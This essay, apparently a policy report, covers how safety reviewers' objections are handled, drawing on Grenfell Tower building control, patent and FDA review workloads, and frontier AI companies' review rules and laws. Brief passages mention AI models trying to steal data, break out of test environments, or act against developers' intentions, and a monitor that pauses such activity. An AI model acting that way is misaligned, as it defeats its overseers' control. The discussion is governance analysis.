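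As at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, people reacted to what they believed had happened to someone else. Correcting the story helps, but a doctor who has just made a mistake may not want to depend on the details of an old trial. Denmark's law is easier to trust because it specifies in advance who can see a report and makes it an offence to reveal the reporter's name.

### Where the line is, and who draws it

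An organisation with a just culture punishes recklessness and deliberate violations but not honest mistakes. Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic control in Europe, defines a just culture as one that protects staff whose actions fit their training and experience, but where "gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated" (FlightGlobal's *Eurocontrol*).

The psychologist James Reason explained the need for such a rule in his foreword to the Global Aviation Information Network's guide. He thought the "no-blame" approach of the 1990s was better than punishing everyone but failed to deal with people who knowingly and repeatedly took dangerous risks. Aviation organisations that had tried to decide which actions deserved blame generally put only about 10% of the actions that contributed to bad events in that category. In principle, people could report the other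 90% without fear.

The hard cases lie between honest error and recklessness. Suppose a reviewer approves a product after overlooking a warning on page 80 of a test report. If they read the report with reasonable care, this is an honest error. If they skimmed it because they wanted to go home, they were careless. If they knew the report contained an unresolved danger and signed without reading it, they were reckless. The product may fail in the same way in all three cases, so you can't tell them apart by the outcome.

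New Zealand's aviation regulator chose to punish recklessness but not ordinary negligence, because it thought people would report more if they knew that only reckless behaviour would get them into trouble. But the country's Civil Aviation Act still made carelessness an offence, and the regulator believed this was why many people hesitated to report despite its lenient policy.

Prosecutors can undermine a regulator's promise too. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines crew abandoned a take-off in poor visibility at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport when they saw a Boeing 747 in their way. Dutch police prosecuted three air traffic controllers over the incident in 2000, according to FlightGlobal. Eurocontrol cited it as an example of how prosecution can create a "don't get caught" culture, Moxon reported. A criminal trial may sometimes be necessary, particularly when someone has died, but an employer should not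 promise staff immunity that only a legislature can give.

The people who judge an error within an organisation may also have different aims. *Are Errors in Air Traffic Control*, a thesis from Lund University, found that controllers treated technical errors as less serious than moral breaches because they needed to trust each other. Colleagues may therefore forgive too much, while a manager may be tempted to call a reviewer's honest mistake reckless if that reviewer has been delaying the manager's projects.

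Denmark's air traffic control company leaves much of this judgment to its incident investigators. They are trained in investigation, and most still work as controllers, so they understand the job. They can reveal a reporter's name to management only for gross negligence, substance abuse or a problem with competence. However, they are company employees, which could matter if an incident embarrassed the company's leaders.

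Reason argued that an organisation should negotiate the line before anything goes wrong. A safety organisation could agree on examples with its reviewers, such as the three versions of the overlooked warning, and write them into its rules. A small panel could then decide, after a miss, which example the case most resembled. Like the panels that hear objections at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the panel could include someone from a list the reviewer supplied and exclude anyone with authority over the reviewer.

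## Too many approvals for one reviewer: Grenfell Tower and patent examination

If a reviewer misses a warning on page 80 because they have a hundred other reports to read, whoever set the workload shares the blame. The surveyor who approved the refurbishment of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, remembered handling between 120 and 130 projects at once. Research on American patent examiners and drug reviewers suggests that people who are short of time approve more applications they should have refused. Giving each reviewer fewer cases reduces the blame on any one person, but it prevents mistakes only if someone examines each case more carefully.

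### What the surveyor did not check

Between 2012 and 2016 the tower's managers had it refurbished and covered in aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns easily. On 14 June 2017 a fire in one flat spread to the panels and up the building, killing 72 people.

The local council, Kensington and Chelsea, had a legal duty to check the work against the building regulations. Its building control department examined plans and inspected sites. John Hoban, a senior surveyor who had worked there for over 25 years, took on the project in late 2013. He had never handled the cladding of a high-rise block of flats.

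The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) traces Hoban's decisions. The architects applied for approval in August 2014, but their drawings arrived nearly two months later and did not show the proposed type of panel or insulation. On 10 November the council's own fire engineer, Paul Hanson, advised that the department could not approve the plans because they lacked information about the smoke ventilation system. Eight days later, Hoban told the architects that a formal decision would follow shortly. He had overruled Hanson without recording why. He said he had attached conditions to the approval, but nobody has found a record of them.

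A fire consultant's report had left its conclusion about fire spreading over the outside walls to a later version, which Hoban never asked for. He also accepted a claim that the insulation had passed a large fire test, without checking the design of the tested wall, which differed from Grenfell's. He made no visits between 15 May and 17 August 2015, although workers were installing the cladding around that time. In July 2016 he had the department issue a completion certificate, which he later agreed was a mistake.

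Hoban told the inquiry he had repeatedly asked for the missing details. The inquiry was not persuaded, because he had put very little in writing. The department also used to throw out parts of its paper files when a job closed, and it lost the Grenfell file altogether. If Hoban did ask, a proper decision record would have protected him.

### How the work piled up

The council restructured the department in September 2013. According to Inside Housing's *Austerity measures left council inspector who approved Grenfell ‘reviewing 130 projects at once’*, the aim was to make it pay for itself, and the team shrank from 12 people to four or five. By 2016 Hoban was covering work that three colleagues used to do. His manager, John Allen, said the department had lost £500,000 in 2012 and that several people had taken voluntary redundancy as private competitors won business from it.

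Before the restructuring, Allen had handled the larger and more complicated buildings himself. Afterwards, each surveyor took every job from one area, or "patch", however difficult it was. Grenfell was on another officer's patch, but Allen's deputy felt he was too busy to take it and had friends in the tower, so it went to Hoban.

The figure of 120 to 130 projects is Hoban's own recollection. One of the architects remembered him saying "hundreds" and suspected he was exaggerating. According to the Fire Protection Association's summary of the hearings, Allen told the inquiry that the highest count he had seen was 121, of which only about 30 were current jobs. The rest had not started or had gone 90 days without an inspection. Hoban and Allen could both be right, because a project can stay open for months without needing much attention. Estimating the hours each job needs would therefore be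 a better way to control workload than limiting the number of open files.

Allen denied that his staff were overstretched. But his notes of their monthly meetings, which he disclosed only after giving evidence, show he knew Hoban was struggling to make site visits between May 2014 and October 2015. The department still gave Hoban another patch in April 2015. Hoban said he took on about 55 extra jobs that summer and made them his priority, partly because he thought Grenfell already had plenty of supervision.

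Hoban also said he had asked for help that April and that nobody took up his suggestions. Allen replied that Hoban had never specifically asked for more time on Grenfell. The inquiry concluded that Hoban did not feel able to ask his manager for support and had nobody else to go to. Perhaps he complained that the office needed more staff but did not say outright that he could no longer check a particular building properly, which would have been much harder for a senior surveyor to admit. He resigned about ten weeks before the fire.

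### How the inquiry divided the blame

The inquiry gave Hoban "primary responsibility" for the department's failure to deal properly with the project. But it also found that an excessive workload and poor management had hampered him, and that the poor management contributed significantly to the failure. Allen had not noticed the gaps in Hoban's knowledge, and the department had no quality checks that might have caught his errors. The council bore considerable responsibility for the tower's dangerous condition, as did others, including the architects.

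This division seems fair, though a single case cannot show how much a lighter load would have helped and how much better training would have. Hoban did not know how the panels' polyethylene core would behave in a fire, and he had not read the main industry guide to cladding fire tests. More time with the drawings would not have fixed that, but a lighter load might have given him time to ask Hanson, who had warned Allen in December 2013 that manufacturers made misleading claims about how their products performed in fires.

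### Patent examiners with less time

The US Patent and Trademark Office provides a better test because it gives examiners less time for each application when it promotes them. Examiners get 19 hours on average, and each promotion to a higher pay grade cuts their time by roughly 10% to 15%, typically two or three hours. Those at the top get about half as long as those at the bottom.

Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through a series of promotions. After promotion, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the additional patents were of below-average quality.

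Following the same people matters because examiners who win promotion may differ from those who don't, but it does not rule out every other explanation. Written Description's *Frakes & Wasserman on Time-Crunched Patent Examiners* (2014), a blog post by an academic who had commented on the paper at a conference, cites earlier research by Mark Lemley and Bhaven Sampat that found more experienced examiners grant more patents. But experience builds up gradually, while the time allowance drops at each promotion, so an increase in grants that coincides with promotions suggests that having less time is the cause. A promotion can also bring more independence, and its effect is harder to separate from that of having less time.

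The finding about quality does not by itself show that the extra patents were invalid, because examiners who lower their standard slightly will grant applications that are worse than the average granted one, even if they still deserve a patent. To conclude that the patents were invalid, Frakes and Wasserman had to assume that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) attacked a later paper of theirs for its premise that the office grants many bad patents, but called its conclusions about examiners' time "seemingly innocuous".

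Whether a shortage of time leads to more approvals also depends on the law. Frakes and Wasserman explain that patent examiners must presume an application meets the requirements, so an examiner who runs out of time before finding a flaw tends to grant it. British building control was similar. A council had to pass plans unless they were defective or showed a breach of the regulations, and it normally had five weeks to decide. Hoban could have rejected the Grenfell plans as incomplete, but he said he was trying to "work with" the applicant. If applicants had to prove their case and reviewers were willing to enforce that requirement, a shortage of time would instead lead to more refusals and longer queues.

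### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Since 1992 drug companies have paid the FDA fees, and in return the agency has promised faster decisions. By 2008 it aimed to decide 90% of applications within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. Patients got new medicines sooner. The average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

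In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. They counted a drug if the FDA added a "black box" warning, its strongest, or if the drug left the market. This happened to 14% of drugs approved near the deadline and 3% of the others.

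The FDA said it could not reproduce these numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. That July Carpenter published corrected figures for drugs approved between 1993 and 2005. They showed problems with 15% of the 88 drugs approved shortly before their deadlines and 5% of the 226 others. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reported that he admitted leaving out four or five warnings but said many were also missing from the agency's own records.

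Those percentages amount to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. Chance would probably not produce such a gap, but with so few drugs the true difference could plausibly be about two to 18 percentage points. If four of the 13 were misclassified, the near-deadline rate would fall to about 10%. An FDA official also objected that the vast majority of new drugs are approved at or just before the deadline. Only 28% of the drugs in Carpenter's revised data counted as near it, so the two sides had apparently defined "near" differently.

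A bigger problem is that reviewers may need all the available time for difficult drugs. A drug with worrying side effects in its trials would then tend to reach the deadline and get a warning later, even if nobody rushed. The patent study handles this problem better because it compares the same examiners before and after their time was cut, but the drug study is more relevant to safety review because it measures later harm. Together they make it likely that time pressure leads to worse approvals, but they don't show how many mistakes an extra hour would prevent. Psychiatric Times quoted Carpenter and his colleagues as recommending "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines".

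### The arithmetic of blame

Suppose an organisation approves 400 products a year, and each approval has an independent 1% chance of being wrong. The table compares one reviewer who handles all 400 with eight reviewers who handle 50 each.

| Arrangement | Error rate | Errors expected in total | Chance that a given reviewer makes at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 1% | 4 | 98% |
| Eight reviewers, same time per case | 1% | 4 | 39% |
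| Eight reviewers, more time per case | 0.5% | 2 | 22% |

Moving from one reviewer to eight makes each person much less likely to be blamed, but it makes the public safer only if the error rate falls. The error rate may not fall if the eight reviewers each spend an eighth of their week on approvals, because the organisation is still spending the same number of hours on the same 400 products.

Sharing the cases would still make punishment less arbitrary. If the organisation dismissed anyone who made two wrong approvals in a year, a reviewer with 400 cases would have a 91% chance of losing the job, while an equally careful colleague with 50 would have a 9% chance. Managers should therefore compare error rates rather than error counts, though even the rates will be unreliable for someone with only 50 cases. The same calculation applies to a single senior approver at an AI company, such as Anthropic's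 Responsible Scaling Officer, though probably with far fewer decisions a year.

### Limiting and sorting the work

An organisation that caps caseloads must either hire more reviewers or accept delays. If it receives 400 applications a year and has four reviewers, each limited to 50, the queue will grow by 200 a year. Managers under pressure to clear the queue may then quietly drop the cap.

Review also has to be funded, and relying on fees from applicants can create pressure to approve. Kensington and Chelsea's department was losing customers to private firms, which gave it a reason to be accommodating. Besides more time for patent examiners, Frakes and Wasserman proposed a new fee schedule, because they thought the Patent Office had a financial incentive to grant patents when its income fell short.

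Sorting cases by risk can help the same staff make fewer errors. Suppose 40 of the 400 products are hard cases with a 5.5% error rate, and the other 360 are easy cases with a 0.5% rate, for a total of four errors a year. If reviewers spend four hours on each product, cutting the easy cases to three hours frees enough time to spend 13 hours on each hard one. If the error rate then rises to 0.6% for easy cases but falls to 2% for hard ones, the total drops to about three errors a year, and errors on hard cases drop from 2.2 to 0.8.

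Sorting cases is risky because a dangerous one labelled routine will get less attention than before, as with the NRC's new screening tool. The council's old system might have mislabelled Grenfell in this way. Allen treated the tower as a special project, but the inquiry was not sure that it would have counted as one without its link to a larger school and leisure centre scheme nearby. Without that link, new cladding on a tower block may have looked like a fairly ordinary job.

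Since 2023, England's national Building Safety Regulator, instead of the local council, has had to approve work on higher-risk buildings, mainly tall blocks of flats, before it starts. At first the regulator assembled a team of specialists for each application, and a large backlog built up. Housing Today (2026) reported that in August 2025 the median approval for a new building took 43 weeks, although the legal limit is 12, and only 39% of applications succeeded. RICS, the surveyors' professional body, says the delays led developers to consider other projects, such as data centres.

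A new unit has since cut the wait. The Building Safety Regulator (2026) reported a median wait of 22 weeks for new buildings between April and June 2026, with 89% approved. The higher approval rate could reflect better applications or less demanding reviews, and it will take years to find out which. The wait for work on outside walls, which includes replacing dangerous cladding, was still 35 weeks, with 342 cases in progress. Slow review of this work can put people at risk, because they may be living behind the old cladding while they wait.

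### Rotation and second signatures

Moving reviewers between projects can stop them from trusting the same people too much. Hoban had worked with Grenfell's architects and fire consultants on the school scheme and was reassured to see them again. He did not realise that the fire consultants had largely dropped out of the project in 2014. A surveyor who had never met them might have asked more questions.

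But every change of reviewer risks losing knowledge. Allen had already passed the Grenfell project to Hoban once. In 2012 the architects had sent Allen a cost estimate that mentioned the cladding, yet he told the inquiry he had not known about the cladding until around the time of the 2014 application. He later accepted that he had probably read the estimate. Rotation works only if the records are good enough for a newcomer to take over, and this department's records were too poor for that.

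Kensington and Chelsea Council's *Council publishes first progress update on Grenfell Inquiry commitments* (2025) announced a "four eyes" principle for completion certificates, which adds a second check, and professional accreditation for all building control officers. If a second person independently catches three-quarters of the first one's mistakes, four errors a year would become one.

That assumes the first reviewer stays just as careful. If the first reviewer relaxes because someone else will check, the error rate might double and produce eight errors. A second reviewer who trusts the first and catches only half would leave four, as many as before, after 400 extra checks. If those checks fall on the same overworked team, each reviewer will have even less time for their own cases.

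Something like this happened at Grenfell without a formal second signature. Hoban trusted the architects to know the regulations, while others on the project told the inquiry that they had relied on building control to make sure the work complied. Hoban said he "did not realise they thought that". The completion certificate carried Allen's name, although Hoban had decided to issue it.

To avoid this, an organisation could make each signer responsible for a stated question and have them write down what they checked before they see the other's answer. It could also reserve second signatures for high-risk cases to keep the extra work manageable. The signers should have different expertise, since two surveyors with the same training may both fail to recognise a dangerous panel. If the council had required its fire engineer's signature as well as the surveyor's, Hoban could not have approved the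 plans in November 2014 over Hanson's advice. But Hanson's objection was about smoke ventilation, so requiring his signature would have prevented the disaster only if someone had also asked him to check the cladding.

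## What frontier AI companies write down about safety reviews

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish rules for deciding whether a model is safe enough to develop further or release. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft all say who makes the final decision, and their staff must write down a good deal of evidence. But none of the four promises to answer an overruled reviewer in writing, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must when an employee files a differing professional opinion.

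### Who can overrule a reviewer at OpenAI

A member of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can be overruled at two levels. The group's chair makes any final decision the group needs, and the chief executive or a designee can then reject the group's recommendation. These rules are in an appendix to the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI last revised in April 2025.

According to the appendix, the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'" a release by withholding its advice, because the leadership can decide without it. A company needs some rule like this, or a group that never reached a conclusion could block a release indefinitely. But the appendix does not require the leadership to explain why it went ahead without the group.

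OpenAI documents the reports the group receives, along with the group's decision and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive information. They can then compare the recommendation with what the company did, and could find out whether leadership had overruled the whole group.

A disagreement within the group is harder to see because the framework has no rule about recording minority views. If two of five members think a model is unsafe and the chair sides with the other three, the leadership might receive a single recommendation and never learn about the split. Even the 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq printed the State Department bureau's main dissent.

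The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. But the appendix gives the group no right to appeal to the committee, and the leadership doesn't have to tell the committee each time the leadership rejects the group's advice. NASA's staff, by contrast, must report every formal dissent at least two levels above the original decision.

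The leadership also appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve for one year, and the leadership can reappoint them. OpenAI wants both continuity and fresh perspectives, but a member who hopes to stay has a reason not to annoy the people whose launches the group reviews. Leaver's research on electricity regulators, a very different field, suggests longer terms can make officials more willing to act. A single term of two or three years might make the group more independent and still bring in new people.

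### A written reason for accepting the risk

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new laws in California and Europe. It said the older framework remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The older framework defines serious harm as thousands of people killed or badly hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The newer one includes risks of a single incident that kills more than 50 people or costs $1 billion, so a reviewer can use it to raise dangers that the older framework would not cover.

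In the newer framework, OpenAI also commits to writing down why it accepts the remaining risk and what could undo that reasoning. For instance, staff might accept a model's hacking ability because the model loses track of long tasks. That reasoning would fail if a new tool let the model work reliably for a week.

For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI says it will reassess the risks and update its report on the model, as appropriate, if it has reasonable grounds to think that its case has been materially undermined. Its examples include a serious incident and further training that changes what the model can do. A failed condition does not automatically take a model off the market. OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. One reason it can skip an update is that it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

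This is a useful addition to a decision record because a reviewer who loses the argument can later point to a stated condition without reopening the whole dispute. But the framework doesn't require the justification to include objections, or specify who has to sign it.

### What changed at OpenAI in the summer of 2026

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July. Constantin (2026) relayed that report in *OpenAI preparedness team* and then added the company's denial. A spokesperson said the team still existed and that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

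The two accounts disagree about whether a team still exists, but agree that senior staff within existing teams are responsible for particular risks. Nobody appears to have lost a job. Constantin's main concern was that no single team now had an overview of all the risks. This could matter for a danger that involves several subjects, such as a model that hacks into a laboratory to help someone make a weapon. The formal review rules did not change, because they make the Safety Advisory Group responsible for advising the leadership and don't mention a Preparedness team. The group may now have to do more to combine the separate assessments.

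Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI must halt further development of a model with "Critical" hacking abilities until it has specified safeguards and security controls for that level. The company had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 7 August 2026, it determined that its Astra model might have done so. Eleven days later, the company was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

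OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that in the meantime the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Many Astra workloads stayed paused, while others continued under stricter security. The announcement does not say who judged the new controls good enough for the remaining work, or whether anyone on the advisory group disagreed. The FDA's file on a drug approval must include both pieces of information.

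The same announcement includes a good rule about the burden of proof. OpenAI's monitoring system watches for models that try to steal data or break out of their test environment. If it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Staff therefore don't have to prove danger, which NASA's shuttle engineers had to do. Someone who stops an expensive training run is following instructions, so a false alarm should do little harm to their reputation.

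The rule applies to software alerts, but a company could extend it to objections from people. For example, a reviewer's signed objection might pause a release for two working days, or until the decision-maker answers it in writing, whichever comes first. This would be long enough to force a reply without giving one person a veto.

### How objections travel at Anthropic

Anthropic sends its reviewers' criticism higher up, under rules in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). That version took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest on 2 December. Every three to six months, the company publishes a risk report on its released models and some that it uses only internally.

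Internal experts assess the risks and draft the report. The company then asks other staff to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and usually consults trusted outsiders too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, receive the report and the feedback. The two officials decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any related plans can go ahead. They must then promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the board.

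A critic's comments therefore reach people above the chief executive and the officer, who may have rejected them. This should reduce the chance that an objection never reaches the top, as happened before the Challenger launch. But the chief executive and the officer don't have to answer the feedback. The report must explain why the benefits justify the risks, but it could omit a reviewer's strongest objection. The policy also doesn't say what happens if the two disagree.

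The two cannot approve a report by themselves if the decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's model adds little danger because competitors' models are already dangerous. In that case, the board and the trust must both approve the report. The extra check makes sense because every company in a race can use the same argument. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the competitor.

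Anthropic can release a model between risk reports, which follow their own schedule. It must publish a separate analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. In a later report, the company also reviews whether certain decisions to use a new model internally seem reasonable in light of new information. This could help reviewers learn, but to limit outcome bias the company should first ask whether each decision was reasonable given what the reviewers knew at the time.

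### Who else sees the risk report

At least 200 employees receive the final report without redactions, and all staff with regular clearance receive a lightly redacted version. These readers can raise concerns if they think the public version leaves out something important. That makes it harder to mislead the public, since at least 200 people would know. But the policy doesn't give them the internal feedback, so they might not learn that a colleague had objected.

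Outside reviewers comment on the report's reasoning and redactions, and Anthropic cannot stop them from publishing their concerns, although they must protect confidential information. A reviewing organisation cannot have a financial stake in Anthropic, and its income and success should not depend entirely on companies like Anthropic. The trust must approve the choice of reviewers. According to Anthropic (2026), the trust gained this power in April, along with the power to request a review.

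Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only if the trust requests one, or if a report covers a model that has reached the policy's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits important information. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and have 30 days to comment. By then the chief executive and the officer have normally made their decision. Anthropic says it will try to move towards completing outside reviews before the board and the trust consider the report.

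In November, OpenAI began a pilot in which outsiders assess its models and safeguards. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that will take part: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The arrangements include procedures for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had said that outside researchers would get "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Outside assessors don't risk a promotion at OpenAI by objecting, but they can object only to what the company lets them see.

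Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives little prominence to disagreement among the company's staff. It has a long chapter on the danger that models might act against their developers' intentions. It also includes a section on the review that takes place before staff use a new model internally, and about two pages on the Claude model's review of the risk assessment, but no separate section on human reviewers' objections. It would be odd if readers could find out Claude's view of the assessment more easily than the human reviewers' views. A short list of the main internal criticisms, with names removed and a reply to each, would fix this without publishing anyone's private comments.

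The chapter's headings also describe some dangers as "very unlikely" and others as "somewhat unlikely". Such words need numbers beside them. Even on the fixed scale that American intelligence agencies use, two reviewers could agree that a danger is "very unlikely" while one thinks it is four times as likely as the other does.

### One officer with six jobs

Anthropic's policy gives the Responsible Scaling Officer at least six duties:

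- proposing changes to the policy
- approving decisions to develop or release models
- checking major contracts against the policy
- overseeing how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work has enough resources
- receiving and addressing reports that someone may have broken the policy
- deciding what the policy means when it is unclear

The number of decisions is probably manageable, unlike Hoban's caseload at Kensington and Chelsea, but the officer's overlapping duties are a greater difficulty. An employee who thinks a release broke the policy might be complaining to the same officer who approved the release and interpreted the disputed rule.

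Anthropic has partly dealt with this. Staff can report a possible breach anonymously or under their own names, and choose who receives the report. The choices include at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company promises to investigate promptly, document what it finds and protect whoever made the report from retaliation. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, whether or not the company found a breach. In March 2026, Anthropic published a revised procedure that lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach. This should help someone who has a doubt but doesn't want to accuse anyone.

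The reporting procedure covers breaches of the policy, but many safety disputes don't involve one. An officer could follow every step and still underestimate a risk. A reviewer who thinks this has happened can give feedback on the report but can't use the procedure to demand a second opinion. An outside firm's yearly review won't help either, because the firm checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were right. The FDA's agency-wide board had the same limitation when it considered Unger's appeal over eteplirsen.

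Splitting the officer's job would be a fairly easy improvement. One person could approve releases while another received complaints and interpreted disputed rules. This would be somewhat less efficient, because the person who knows the policy best would no longer handle everything, but employees would know that the person judging their complaint was not the one who approved the release.

In October 2024 Anthropic publicly admitted that it had fallen short of its policy in several ways during the first year. It had finished one set of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that this would avoid rushed work. The change may have been sensible, but Anthropic should expect some scepticism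 about it because it followed a missed deadline.

### Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* relies on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model's risks are acceptable. If a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, the company generally releases it only after a corporate governance body judges the safety case adequate. The February 2025 version named three bodies that might review the company's plans: an AGI Safety Council, a Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. A September 2025 revision extended safety cases to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

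The framework gives the decision to a council, which could make it harder for one executive to ignore a warning. But it doesn't explain how the council decides when its members disagree, or whether anyone records the minority's view. Group decisions can also make responsibility less clear, because no individual has to sign the reason for going ahead.

Microsoft's framework, also from February 2025, is clearer about who is responsible. Staff send their assessments to the executives in charge of AI governance, with a recommendation that must argue that the company has adequately reduced the risks and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risks. The executives or their delegates decide. Employees can report concerns anonymously and are promised protection from retaliation, but nobody has to write the case against release.

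| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Main written record |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate, though the board can reverse the decision | The group's reasoning and a justification for the remaining risk |
| Anthropic | Internal experts and staff who comment on the report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and trust in some cases | Risk report, with internal feedback for the board and trust |
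| Google DeepMind | Staff who prepare the safety case | A corporate governance body | Safety case |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model | Responsible executives or their delegates | Assessments and a recommendation for release |

### What governments require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to addressing how a company treats its reviewers. All four of these companies signed it, which helps them show that they comply with the AI Act. One measure commits them to promoting a "healthy risk culture". The code's examples include letting staff challenge decisions about serious risks, giving risk assessors enough independence, and finding through anonymous surveys that staff are comfortable raising concerns.

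Another example is not retaliating against workers who take information about serious risks to the authorities. The code counts dismissal, poor evaluations and hostile working conditions as retaliation. NRC staff complained about poor evaluations, and Starliner's engineers complained about hostile working conditions. But these are examples of what a healthy culture might look like, and a company does not have to adopt every one. A company that does run a survey should learn from the NRC and include people who have left.

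OpenAI's written justification also comes from the code. Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report that explains why a model's risks are acceptable, under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail, and how the company decided to proceed. The other three companies made the same commitment. The AI Office can therefore ask about internal disagreement even if the public never sees the report.

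California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives safety reviewers more direct protection. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. A company cannot punish them for telling a manager, the state's attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk, if they have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. The law also requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and failing to follow it can bring a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

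If an employee sues and shows that speaking up contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. This rule would help employees who receive bad appraisals like those at the NRC, where retaliation was hard to prove. Large developers must also let these employees report dangers anonymously and give them monthly updates on the investigation.

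The law protects warnings about serious danger better than it protects ordinary doubt. A reviewer who thinks a test was too short, or who puts the risk of disaster at 2%, might struggle to show a "specific and substantial danger". The law's list of who can receive protected disclosures also leaves out journalists and independent evaluators. This is relevant to OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026.

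In September 2026 six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on the safety of advanced AI. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will have to hire auditors before anyone has decided what the auditors should check.

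Those standards could cover how a company treats dissent. An auditor could choose ten past decisions at random, interview the reviewers privately and check whether the record contains the doubts they remember having. If the company had left a serious doubt out of one in five records, a sample of ten would have an 89% chance of including at least one such record. The check would work only if the reviewers trusted the auditor not to tell their managers who had said what.

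### An illustrative decision record

In the invented record below, a company wants to release a model with strong hacking abilities. Each reviewer wrote down a probability before the meeting and could revise it afterwards.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release the model on 12 January to 3,000 security firms whose identities the company has checked |
| Evidence | The model completed 31 of 40 simulated attacks. After the last fix, testers got past its safeguards in 6 of 400 attempts. They had nine days |
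| Risk under review | Within six months, someone uses the model in an attack that causes at least $1 billion in damage and would not have happened without it |
| Objection | The safeguards lead wants three more weeks of testing. All six successful attempts used the same new method, and nobody has had time to study it |
| Reason for overruling | The chief executive puts the risk at 0.4%. Only known customers will have access, and the company can suspend an account within an hour. A three-week delay would cost about $10 million |
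| Signatures | The chief executive signed the reason. The safeguards lead read it, still disagrees and signed the objection |
| Who can read it | All the reviewers, the board's safety committee and the outside auditor |
| Approval ends | 31 March, unless the reviewers meet and the chief executive signs a new decision |
| Findings that reopen it sooner | Testers get past the safeguards in more than 5% of attempts, a customer uses the model in a real attack, or the company plans to widen access. Any reviewer listed here can call the meeting |

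The reviewers also forecast something that the company would find out much sooner, because testing would continue after the release:

| Reviewer | Risk before the meeting | Risk after the meeting | Chance that three more weeks of testing find a reliable way past the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity lead | 0.2% | 0.3% | 15% |
| Safeguards lead | 2% | 2% | 60% |
| Alignment lead | 0.3% | 0.3% | 20% |
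| Outside assessor | 1% | 0.5%, because the company limited access | 35% |

A reader can use these numbers to work out what the argument was about. Suppose the safeguards lead thinks three more weeks of work would cut the risk of a $1 billion attack from 2% to 0.5%. That would prevent an expected $15 million in damage, more than the $10 million cost of waiting. If the chief executive thinks the same work would cut the risk from 0.4% to 0.2%, it would prevent an expected $2 million. They could agree on how to weigh delay against damage and still reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about how much the work would reduce the risk. The board might also notice that the company would pay for the delay, while other people would suffer most of the damage.

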